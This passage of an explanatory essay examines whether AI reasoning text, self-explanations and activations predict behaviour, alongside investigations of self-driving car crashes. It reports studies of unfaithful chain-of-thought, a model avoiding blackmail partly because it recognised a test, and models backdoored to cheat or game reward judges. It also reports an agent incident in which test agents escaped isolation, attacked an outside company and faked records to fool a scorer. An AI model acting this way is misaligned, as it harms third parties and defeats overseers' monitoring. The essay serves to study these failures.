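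Pipitone and colleagues had planned a control group that would work with the same robot without the self-talk, but the pandemic delayed recruitment. As they acknowledge, the results can't separate the effect of the self-talk from the effect of spending a quarter of an hour with a robot. People who meet any friendly robot for the first time might trust it slightly more afterwards.

The researchers also simplified the robot's speech. Each event on the tablet had a code that called up a fixed series of sentences, so that every participant would hear the same thing. Some sentences, such as the robot's statement that the knife belongs on the right, gave listeners a rule they could use to predict its reaction to other requests. Its remarks that the knife was dangerous, and then that a knife couldn't hurt a robot, may have made it seem more human but told listeners nothing about what it would do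 next. A trust score taken after the session can't separate the effects of these two kinds of sentence. The researchers could have separated them by asking participants what the robot would do if told to put the fork in the wrong place.

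## Tests of whether an AI model's reasoning text and activations forecast its behaviour

Developers also train many language models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, reads much like a person working through a problem. The model restates the question, tries an approach, corrects a mistake and settles on an answer. The text seems to give the reasons for a choice as well as the choice itself, so it looks like what the passenger in the braking car needed.

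A reader can use a model's reasoning text to forecast its behaviour only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. The text is part of the model's input when it generates the answer, so it can influence the answer. But the text can also omit something that mattered or include steps that the model doesn't rely on. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning texts short and inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the final answer varied a great deal from task to task.

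Researchers can't easily observe the computation behind an answer, so they usually look for inconsistencies. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for them in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped in the question, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments is wrong, and the model may have been inclined to say yes. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful in these tests, but not entirely faithful.

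### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model's answer changes from C to B, they conclude that the hint caused the change and check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

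*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results of an earlier test of whether models' reasoning text mentions the hints that changed their answers, and repeats the test on other models. In the original test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned only 25% of these hints, and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned 39%. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning text mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

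Young tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second method of judging the same cases raised the overall rate to 82.6%, so these percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Some switches may also be coincidences, because a model whose answers vary can land on the hinted one by chance, and its reasoning text would then be accurate in not mentioning the hint.

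Models acknowledged 79.4% of the effective hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero, so a user who saw only its answers would not have learned about the hints.

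Suppose a model has picked the hinted option, and a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that it would have answered differently without the hint. Suppose the model also mentions 20% of the hints that don't change its answer. If it mentions 70% of the hints that do change its answer, the reader should raise her estimate to 78% when the text mentions the hint and lower it to 27% when it doesn't. If it mentions only 25% of them, the estimates are 56% and 48%, so she learns almost nothing when the text omits the hint.

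The reasoning of newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI said in September 2026 that this was true of its model GPT-6 Astra.

### Learning to forecast from a single run

A model's reasoning text can help predict its behaviour even if the text isn't a faithful explanation. Similarly, a person can learn, without knowing why, that a kitchen robot's arm pauses before it drops a glass. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) apply this idea by training a program, which they call a behaviour forecaster, on many runs of a model and records of what the model did when they ran it again. The forecaster then has to predict the model's behaviour from one run, consisting of the prompt, the reasoning text and the answer.

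The first quantity it predicts is rerun consistency, the chance that another run on the same prompt would give the same answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers can vary. If n runs produce usable answers and c of them agree with the run in question, including that run itself, its rerun consistency is

(c − 1) / (n − 1).

Suppose a model answers "true" in 7 of 10 runs and "false" in the other 3. A run that ended in "true" scores 6/9, or 0.67, and one that ended in "false" scores 2/9, or 0.22. The score measures stability, not correctness, so a model that always makes the same mistake scores 1.

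The second quantity, counterfactual sensitivity, measures how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. Let c₀ be the share of runs that give the answer with the full prompt, and c₁ the share that still give it after the researchers remove one part. The score for that part is

(c₀ − c₁) / c₀,

with negative results set to 0. For example, a prompt might contain the statements "Anne is kind", "Kind people are green" and "Bob is tall", and ask whether Anne is green. The model answers "true" in 9 of 10 runs. Without "Anne is kind", it does so in only 3 of 10, so that statement scores (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67. Without "Bob is tall", it answers "true" every time, so that statement scores 0.

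The training labels come from the model's own behaviour, so nobody has to judge the reasoning text. Levy and colleagues ran the model 10 times on each prompt. To measure counterfactual sensitivity, they also ran it 10 times on each version of the prompt with one statement removed, so a prompt with 20 removable statements took 210 runs. A program extracted the final answers and compared them. For counterfactual sensitivity, they kept only prompts on which the model gave the same answer at least 70% of the time, because they couldn't otherwise separate the effect of a deletion from ordinary variation.

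The forecaster starts as a copy of the model whose behaviour it predicts, with an added component that outputs scores. For counterfactual sensitivity, it receives the prompt again after the answer. This kind of model can use only earlier text at any given point, so repeating the prompt lets it score each statement after processing the reasoning and answer. Once the forecaster is trained, each forecast requires only one run of the original model and one pass of the forecaster.

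### Comparison with ordinary reading

Levy and colleagues mainly studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter model, and repeated the main comparison on the smaller Qwen3.5-2B. The prompts contained logic puzzles, mathematical word problems, or factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same runs and estimated the same quantities, but had not been trained on the smaller models' behaviour.

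The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the forecasts with the order of the true values.

| Model and quantity | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, counterfactual sensitivity | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| OLMo, rerun consistency | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Qwen, counterfactual sensitivity | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
| Qwen, rerun consistency | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |

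The forecaster did better in every row, using less than a ten-thousandth of the readers' estimated computation. For OLMo, its lead was small but statistically significant in counterfactual sensitivity and large in rerun consistency. Much of the consistency lead came from the logic puzzles, where the forecaster scored 0.627 and the readers scored 0.245 and 0.069. Claude did slightly better than the forecaster on the Wikipedia claims, and neither the forecaster nor the readers predicted consistency well on the word problems.

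The forecaster had the advantage of learning both how OLMo writes and how it usually behaves on these types of questions. Levy and colleagues withheld parts of the run to separate the two. Without the reasoning text, the correlation for rerun consistency fell from 0.568 to 0.316, so the text contains information about how stable an answer is. The two large models seem to miss much of this information when they read the text as ordinary English.

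The evidence is weaker for counterfactual sensitivity. Levy and colleagues write that removing the reasoning text hurts both forecasts substantially, but when the prompt was repeated after the answer, removing the text lowered the correlation only from 0.723 to 0.714. Even the lower figure is above the scores of the two readers, who had the full text. On this task, the forecaster's lead probably comes mostly from being familiar with how OLMo handles such prompts.

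A Spearman correlation also measures only how well the forecasts rank the answers. If three answers would recur 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, forecasts of 70%, 80% and 90% would score a perfect 1. Someone who wants to rely only on answers that would recur at least 90% of the time needs the forecast values to be accurate too.

### What happens with a new kind of question

Levy and colleagues then trained forecasters on two of the datasets and tested them on the third, before and after brief further training on that dataset. The readers' scores in the next table come from the main comparison, so their test cases may differ slightly from the forecasters'.

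| New dataset and quantity | Before training on it | After training on it | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, sensitivity | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.574 |
| Logic puzzles, sensitivity | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.601 | 0.649 |
| Word problems, sensitivity | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.775 |
| Wikipedia claims, consistency | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.537 | 0.607 |
| Logic puzzles, consistency | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
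| Word problems, consistency | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.058 | −0.043 |

The forecaster did worse than both readers in five of the six rows before the extra training, and better than both in five of the six afterwards. When the type of question changed, what it had learned about OLMo from familiar questions was therefore less useful than general reading ability, although the forecaster could adapt quickly once it had new examples.

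A trained forecaster did better when the change was smaller. After training on other Wikipedia claims, it predicted OLMo's behaviour on numerical claims better than either reader, without further training. Levy and colleagues also adapted a forecaster to predict whether OLMo would have answered differently without a planted hint. On hints with new wording, it scored 0.800, compared with 0.768 for Claude and 0.668 for GPT-5.4. So a strong reader can do nearly as well as a trained forecaster when the possible influence is explicit in the prompt.

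All of these forecasts concern the same prompt or an edited version of it. With equivalent forecasts, the passenger would know whether the car would brake again at the same gap, and whether it would still brake if the cyclist weren't there. Both facts are useful, and the second helps show what the car responds to, but she couldn't use either to predict what the car will do at an unfamiliar roundabout. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how well the method works on substantially different tasks. Both models are also small, and more faithful reasoning could narrow the gap between trained forecasters and ordinary readers.

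### Do explanations help predict other answers?

The counterfactual simulatability test comes closer to the passenger's problem because it measures whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a related question. Researchers usually credit the version for language models to a 2023 paper by Chen and co-authors. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) divides the test into two phases. The observer first sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related question. She then sees the model's explanation of its first answer and predicts again. The difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped.

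Suppose a model rejects a 12 kg parcel as too heavy for a delivery robot to carry upstairs, and its explanation gives 10 kg as the limit. An observer who reads this will predict that the model will also reject an 11 kg parcel. If the model approves it, her prediction will be wrong because of the explanation, even if the explanation sounded sensible. Without the explanation, she might have guessed only that the limit was somewhere below 12 kg, and been less sure about the 11 kg parcel.

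Early studies of this kind used human observers, but these studies are hard to run at scale, so many researchers now use language models instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these observers can bypass the explanation. For example, an observer that knows the correct answer to the second question may simply predict that the model will give it. If the observer does this in both phases, its accuracy won't change, and a useful explanation will appear not to help. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tries to prevent this shortcut by telling the observer not to assume that the model will be right, even on simple questions.

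Results from 2026 disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers improved predictions of their behaviour in seven domains. It tested some of the most capable models available, using existing related cases rather than ones invented by a language model. It also reports that the models had privileged knowledge of themselves, which would give their explanations an advantage over an outsider's. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes other work in which reasoning text helped observers much more than statements about which parts of the input mattered.

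*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit. Five observer models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8, read transcripts from two Qwen models (8 billion and 397 billion parameters) and predicted how changes to the input would affect the output. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations didn't help any of the five. After further training, their explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models' accounts of what would change their behaviour were specific and confident, but often wrong.

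*Would this change your answer?* suggests that differences between tasks may explain the conflict with the positive results. Explanations are also more likely to help observers who couldn't have worked out the answer without them, which may be why only the weaker observers gained from the trained explanations. Whether an explanation would help a passenger therefore depends partly on what she already knows. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes human users as well as language models. More tests like this would show whether findings from automated observers apply to people.

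### Reading a model's activations

Besides reading the reasoning text and explanations a model writes, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, studies the concepts in a model's activations that the model is ready to put into words. Anthropic's short summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these concepts to the brain activity that people can describe and control, and not to processes such as adjusting posture.

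A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers, h, for every word or word fragment. The Anthropic researchers measured how small changes in h at one layer affect the final layer, both at the same point in the text and later. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. The model already has a matrix W that turns its final-layer numbers into scores for possible words, so the researchers could calculate

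softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those that h would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

The lens can detect steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the middle layers before the model answers "8". When researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions with a hidden step, swaps like this produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. So the words the lens detects were often part of the process that produced the answer, which few tests of reasoning text can establish.

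One representation can also affect several answers. When the researchers swapped the model's representation of France for that of China, the model answered three separate questions with China's capital, language and continent. Someone who knew the model was representing China could have predicted all three answers. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength. Nearly all the swaps between countries succeeded, and none of those between numbers did.

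A word that appears in the lens may also have no effect on the behaviour in question. In another experiment, the model was given a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens. The researchers changed this to "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers say they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will depend on these representations.

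### When a model recognises a test

Some of the study's safety experiments are more directly relevant to new situations. In one, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of blackmail in this scenario would be about 1.7%.

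The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. When the researchers removed these and related concepts from its activations, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or about 7%. It wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. The model had therefore behaved well partly because it believed it was being tested, and it might not believe that in a real situation.

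The experiment doesn't measure how often the model would attempt blackmail in real use. Deleting concepts from a model's activations may affect it in other ways, and the 180 runs used only six prompts. After the deletion, the model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds. But the result is a specific reason not to rely on the clean record alone when predicting the model's behaviour outside the test.

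The researchers also studied two models that other teams had trained to misbehave. One cheats on coding tasks, and the other secretly tailors its answers to score well with the automated judges used in its training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. When the first model began to answer an ordinary request for code that checks credit-card numbers, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". In the second model, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when it was doing a simple multiplication. These words were rare or absent in comparison models without this training.

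This is the study's best evidence that activations could help predict behaviour in new situations, since a sign of a hidden objective on a harmless request could warn of harmful behaviour elsewhere. But the researchers already knew what was wrong with each model when they looked for signs. The deceptive words also appeared in an early version of the cheating model that had studied documents about cheating but hadn't yet practised it on coding tasks, so they may partly reflect what the model had read, not only what it was disposed to do. A stronger test would give people lens readings from unfamiliar models and ask them to forecast, before any misbehaviour, which models would cheat and where. The researchers don't claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model, partly because well-practised behaviour may bypass the representations the lens detects.

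### Can a model report its own state?

Asking the model would be simpler. The Anthropic researchers tested this by telling Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asking what it detected. When they added the representation of "lightning" while the model read the question, it tended to report lightning. Across 100 concepts, it named the planted one in a majority of trials.

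The researchers also asked the question without planting a thought, but wrote the start of the model's reply so that it claimed to have detected one. The model then named an elephant. "Elephant" had appeared in the lens while the model read the question, so the reply reflected something in its activations. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes name what it is representing. It doesn't show how often the model's reports are accurate in ordinary use, or that the model knows where the representation came from.

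Such reports also draw on only a small part of the model's state. In a related experiment, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split the representation of each concept into two parts, one that the lens detects and one that it doesn't. The detected part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the other part. Information outside the reportable part can still guide behaviour. For example, the model breaks lines of text at the right width even though the lens shows no sign of the count.

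Even an accurate view of what a model represents can lead to a wrong forecast. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then forced it to begin its reply with the option it liked less. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been made to choose, even though the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. An observer might have read that word as an objection and expected the model to change course.

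Levy and colleagues tested self-knowledge more directly by asking OLMo to forecast its own behaviour. They gave it the same kind of record as GPT-5.4 and Claude, and in one version they continued the original conversation so that the run appeared as OLMo's own earlier reply. In that version, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.226 with its actual counterfactual sensitivity and 0.159 with its rerun consistency. GPT-5.4 and Claude both did much better on counterfactual sensitivity and about twice as well on rerun consistency. The trained forecaster, which started as a copy of OLMo, did better still, so a version of OLMo could learn to make these forecasts even though OLMo itself did poorly when asked.

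## Accident and incident records: when circumstances changed

After a fatal crash, investigators can often read what the car's software recorded in the seconds before it, though they can't rerun the crash with something changed, as Levy and colleagues could with a language model. These records cover situations that no researcher designed, with real people in the road. We can use them to check whether the facts that would have helped the passenger in the three-car example also explain failures on real streets, and whether anyone could have used those facts in time.

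### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the software's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact.

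Uber's test cars had travelled this 11-mile route about 50,000 times. If the software made all those trips without hitting a pedestrian, the 3/n rule would put the rate of such collisions at about one in 17,000 trips at most. Uber's list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, which covered all its test sites since September 2016, suggested that the more likely danger came from other vehicles. In 33 cases, another vehicle had hit the test car, usually from behind. Test cars had hit a bollard and a parked car, but no people.

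This time, someone was crossing at night where there was no crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the software's design did not account for that. The software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave objects in the "other" class no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

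| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
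| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its path |

The car detected the woman early, and a few seconds of her positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road. But the software lost this history each time it changed her classification. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software had a short history, but it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, so it expected her to stay to the car's left. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB notes that if it had continuously classified her as one, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross.

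The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared but had to build up to this gradually. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in a little over two seconds without braking. A correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would therefore have left enough room to stop, but the software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

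Even then, the car didn't brake hard. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed a one-second pause in which the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over. After the pause, the car would brake to its limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The data show that the software wrongly predicted where the woman was going, then followed a braking rule that most people would not have expected. An onlooker might have wrongly concluded that the car valued speed over her life.

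The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved the pedestrian. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the system avoided her in 17 of 20 variations of her movements. But it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Someone who had seen the same model brake for pedestrians in ordinary use would have been wrong to expect this car to do the same.

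Uber relied on its operator to handle emergencies, but she spent about a third of the drive looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also found that her knowledge of the system was not a factor; knowing more about the software would not have helped her while she wasn't watching the road.

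The facts could have helped the people who decided how to test the car. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's known kinds of limitation, including its inability to predict this woman's path. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object. By Uber's own estimate, the new version would have recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019), but Uber made that estimate after the crash had shown which situation the software had to handle.

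### The Cruise car that pulled over

The software in Tempe mispredicted what would happen next, while the software in a San Francisco crash misjudged what had just happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in the lane next to a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

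Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car, but then misclassified its collision with her as a side impact, which led it to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi failed to detect where the woman was and misjudged its own position and which part of it had hit her. The findings about her location seem to conflict, but they probably refer to the moments before and after she ended up on the ground.

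Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a minor side collision. Suppose a bystander knew that the taxi pulled over after side impacts and stayed put after hitting someone in front of it. The bystander would have seen the woman in front of the taxi and predicted, wrongly, that it would stay put. Although she knew the rule, she would also have needed to know how the taxi had classified the collision. This is the problem Thellman and Ziemke describe, with much worse consequences than when a delivery robot fails to detect a pedestrian.

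Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles a month later. The US car-safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes Cruise's explanation that its cars might wrongly pull over after hitting someone low on the ground in front of them. Trips by the other 949 vehicles could not have provided independent evidence that this response was safe, because they also ran affected software and would probably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances.

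### Waymo and the school buses

Both of those investigations explain a single collision. The investigations of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, concern a recurring failure that caused no reported collisions. Waymo's cars had already driven many millions of miles on public roads, but in the school year that began in 2025, they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children and had their lights flashing and stop signs extended.

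NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, which was based on a media report of one case in Atlanta. According to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Texas officials then counted at least 19 cases since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December to update their software, but more cases followed in January.

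The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car with no one inside was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

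A parent at the bus stop who saw the car stop, wait and then drive on might have concluded that it was impatient, that it thought the children had finished boarding, or that it was copying the four human drivers who had passed the bus while the car waited. The car's message to the assistant suggests instead that it was unsure whether it had to wait. It asked a sensible question and received a wrong answer. To predict what this car will do at another bus, a passenger therefore needs to know something about the people who answer its questions as well as about its software.

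These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not said that a remote assistant was involved in the other cases. If the earlier cars failed to recognise the bus or its signals, better recognition might prevent those failures, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully solve the problem. He expected a final report to take one to two years. Audacy reports that the NTSB has added a case from 25 March 2026 to its investigation.

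Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told reporters that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports both his statement and the Austin school district's count of about two dozen violations. The count doesn't necessarily contradict his claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo's cars met 5,000 stopped buses and passed 25 of them, or 0.5%, while human drivers passed 2%. The cars would be safer on average, but a parent would still need to know whether her child's stop resembled the ones where they failed. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus, but one morning isn't enough to establish a rate for either group.

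### The July 2026 agent incident

An incident in July 2026 left a much fuller record of what the systems were trying to do. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

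Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning text. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, though the test's developers had not meant to include such tasks.

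Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers the test required. METR understands that they could have passed just by submitting them. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR concludes that the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

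An observer who knew only that the agents wanted to pass would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. To predict that they would keep going, she would also have needed to know about their false belief. She couldn't have relied on their awareness of the rules to stop them. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents who had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

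OpenAI's technical report gives a somewhat different account, describing the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The difference matters for prediction because an agent looking for answers should stop once it has them, while one trying to understand the scorer may keep searching. METR's account better explains why agents that already had the answers continued. But different agents may have had different aims, and some looked for useful material from similar tests.

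METR calls its answers preliminary for several reasons. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so METR thinks the summaries may be too charitable. METR also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied. The researchers could not run the internal research model to test their explanations.

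Much of the evidence about aims comes from reasoning text, which may not be faithful, but here the researchers could compare it with the agents' messages and actions. Many agents wanted to alter the record of their actions to fool the scorer, and in about 7% of the transcripts they succeeded in faking an action in small tests. They showed little interest in altering their reasoning, however. METR isn't sure why, but that lack of interest makes it less likely that they wrote the reasoning to mislead a reader.

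After the incident, OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that the models had learned to cheat on tasks, probe systems beyond their assignments and improvise ways of communicating. In some cases, the training had rewarded this behaviour. A monitoring tool had also raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

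The review also shows which conditions made this behaviour more likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents that could work for longer were more likely to take part. Someone who knew that a new task was impossible and that the agent had plenty of time could have used these patterns to predict trouble, even without understanding the agent's reasoning.

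The setup also seems to matter a great deal. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the model showed more than 100 times less of this behaviour in the same kind of test when it ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. If this holds up, it would be a mistake to predict how the model behaves in those products from how often it misbehaved in the test, or to infer from good behaviour in the products that it would be safe with different instructions.

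### What the explanations could have predicted

These cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often the same inner state leads to no harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of an object on 5,000 of the 50,000 trips. The changes would help explain the death in Tempe, but anyone who forecast a death on each of those trips would have been wrong 4,999 times. To forecast harm from an inner state, researchers also need records of the trips on which nothing happened.

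Investigators also know the outcome before they look for its cause, so they can pick out the relevant facts more easily. In Tempe, the important rules were part of the design before the crash. An engineer who knew them could have asked what would happen if the software kept reclassifying an object that was crossing the road. She might not have guessed that a woman pushing a bicycle would trigger the problem, but tests with unusual pedestrians could have revealed it.

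The Cruise collision would have been much harder to forecast. Fox Business reports that Exponent said the taxi could not have predicted the accident. To forecast what the taxi did next, someone would have had to imagine a person lying low in front of it and know that its software would misread the impact. Someone who thought to run a test with a dummy on the ground might have exposed the problem.

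After a dozen similar reports, the school district could reasonably expect another violation without knowing why Waymo's cars had failed. The next bus stop would closely resemble the earlier ones, and a record of failures can be much more informative than a record of successes. An explanation becomes useful when someone changes the system. By issuing the recall, Waymo in effect predicted that the updated cars would stop for school buses. If the cars in the later cases had received the update, that prediction was wrong, and Waymo had either misunderstood the cause or fixed only part of it.

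### Recording what the system believed

All of these explanations depended on recorded data. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously record what the robot's sensors detect and relevant data about its internal state. These records would help investigators find out how and why a robot caused an accident, so that someone can be held responsible. Winfield and Jirotka also argued that the public is unlikely to trust robots without this kind of transparency.

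*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the proposal into a draft standard that covers a robot's sensor and motor data and its control decisions. In Robohub (2021), Winfield calls the device a simple data logger but argues that investigating a robot accident without one is more or less impossible.

The Tempe crash shows what such a recorder adds to a video. In footage from the car's forward-facing cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, so an investigator with only the video might have concluded that the car had almost no time to react. The software's data showed that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had misjudged her path. That error required Uber's engineers to change the software, whereas they would have fixed late detection with better sensors.

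A recorder that runs all the time would also store data from uneventful trips. Researchers could use this data to count how often a car changes its classification of an object without causing harm, and then test whether the changes help forecast anything. This goes beyond the purpose Winfield and Jirotka proposed for the recorder, and companies would have to keep and share far more data than an accident investigation needs.

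For AI agents, a transcript already serves part of the recorder's purpose, but the July incident exposed two weaknesses. An agent may be able to tamper with the record, so developers need to keep a copy that it can't reach. A transcript also shows only what an agent did, not what it would have done under slightly different conditions. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR also wants them to interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents.

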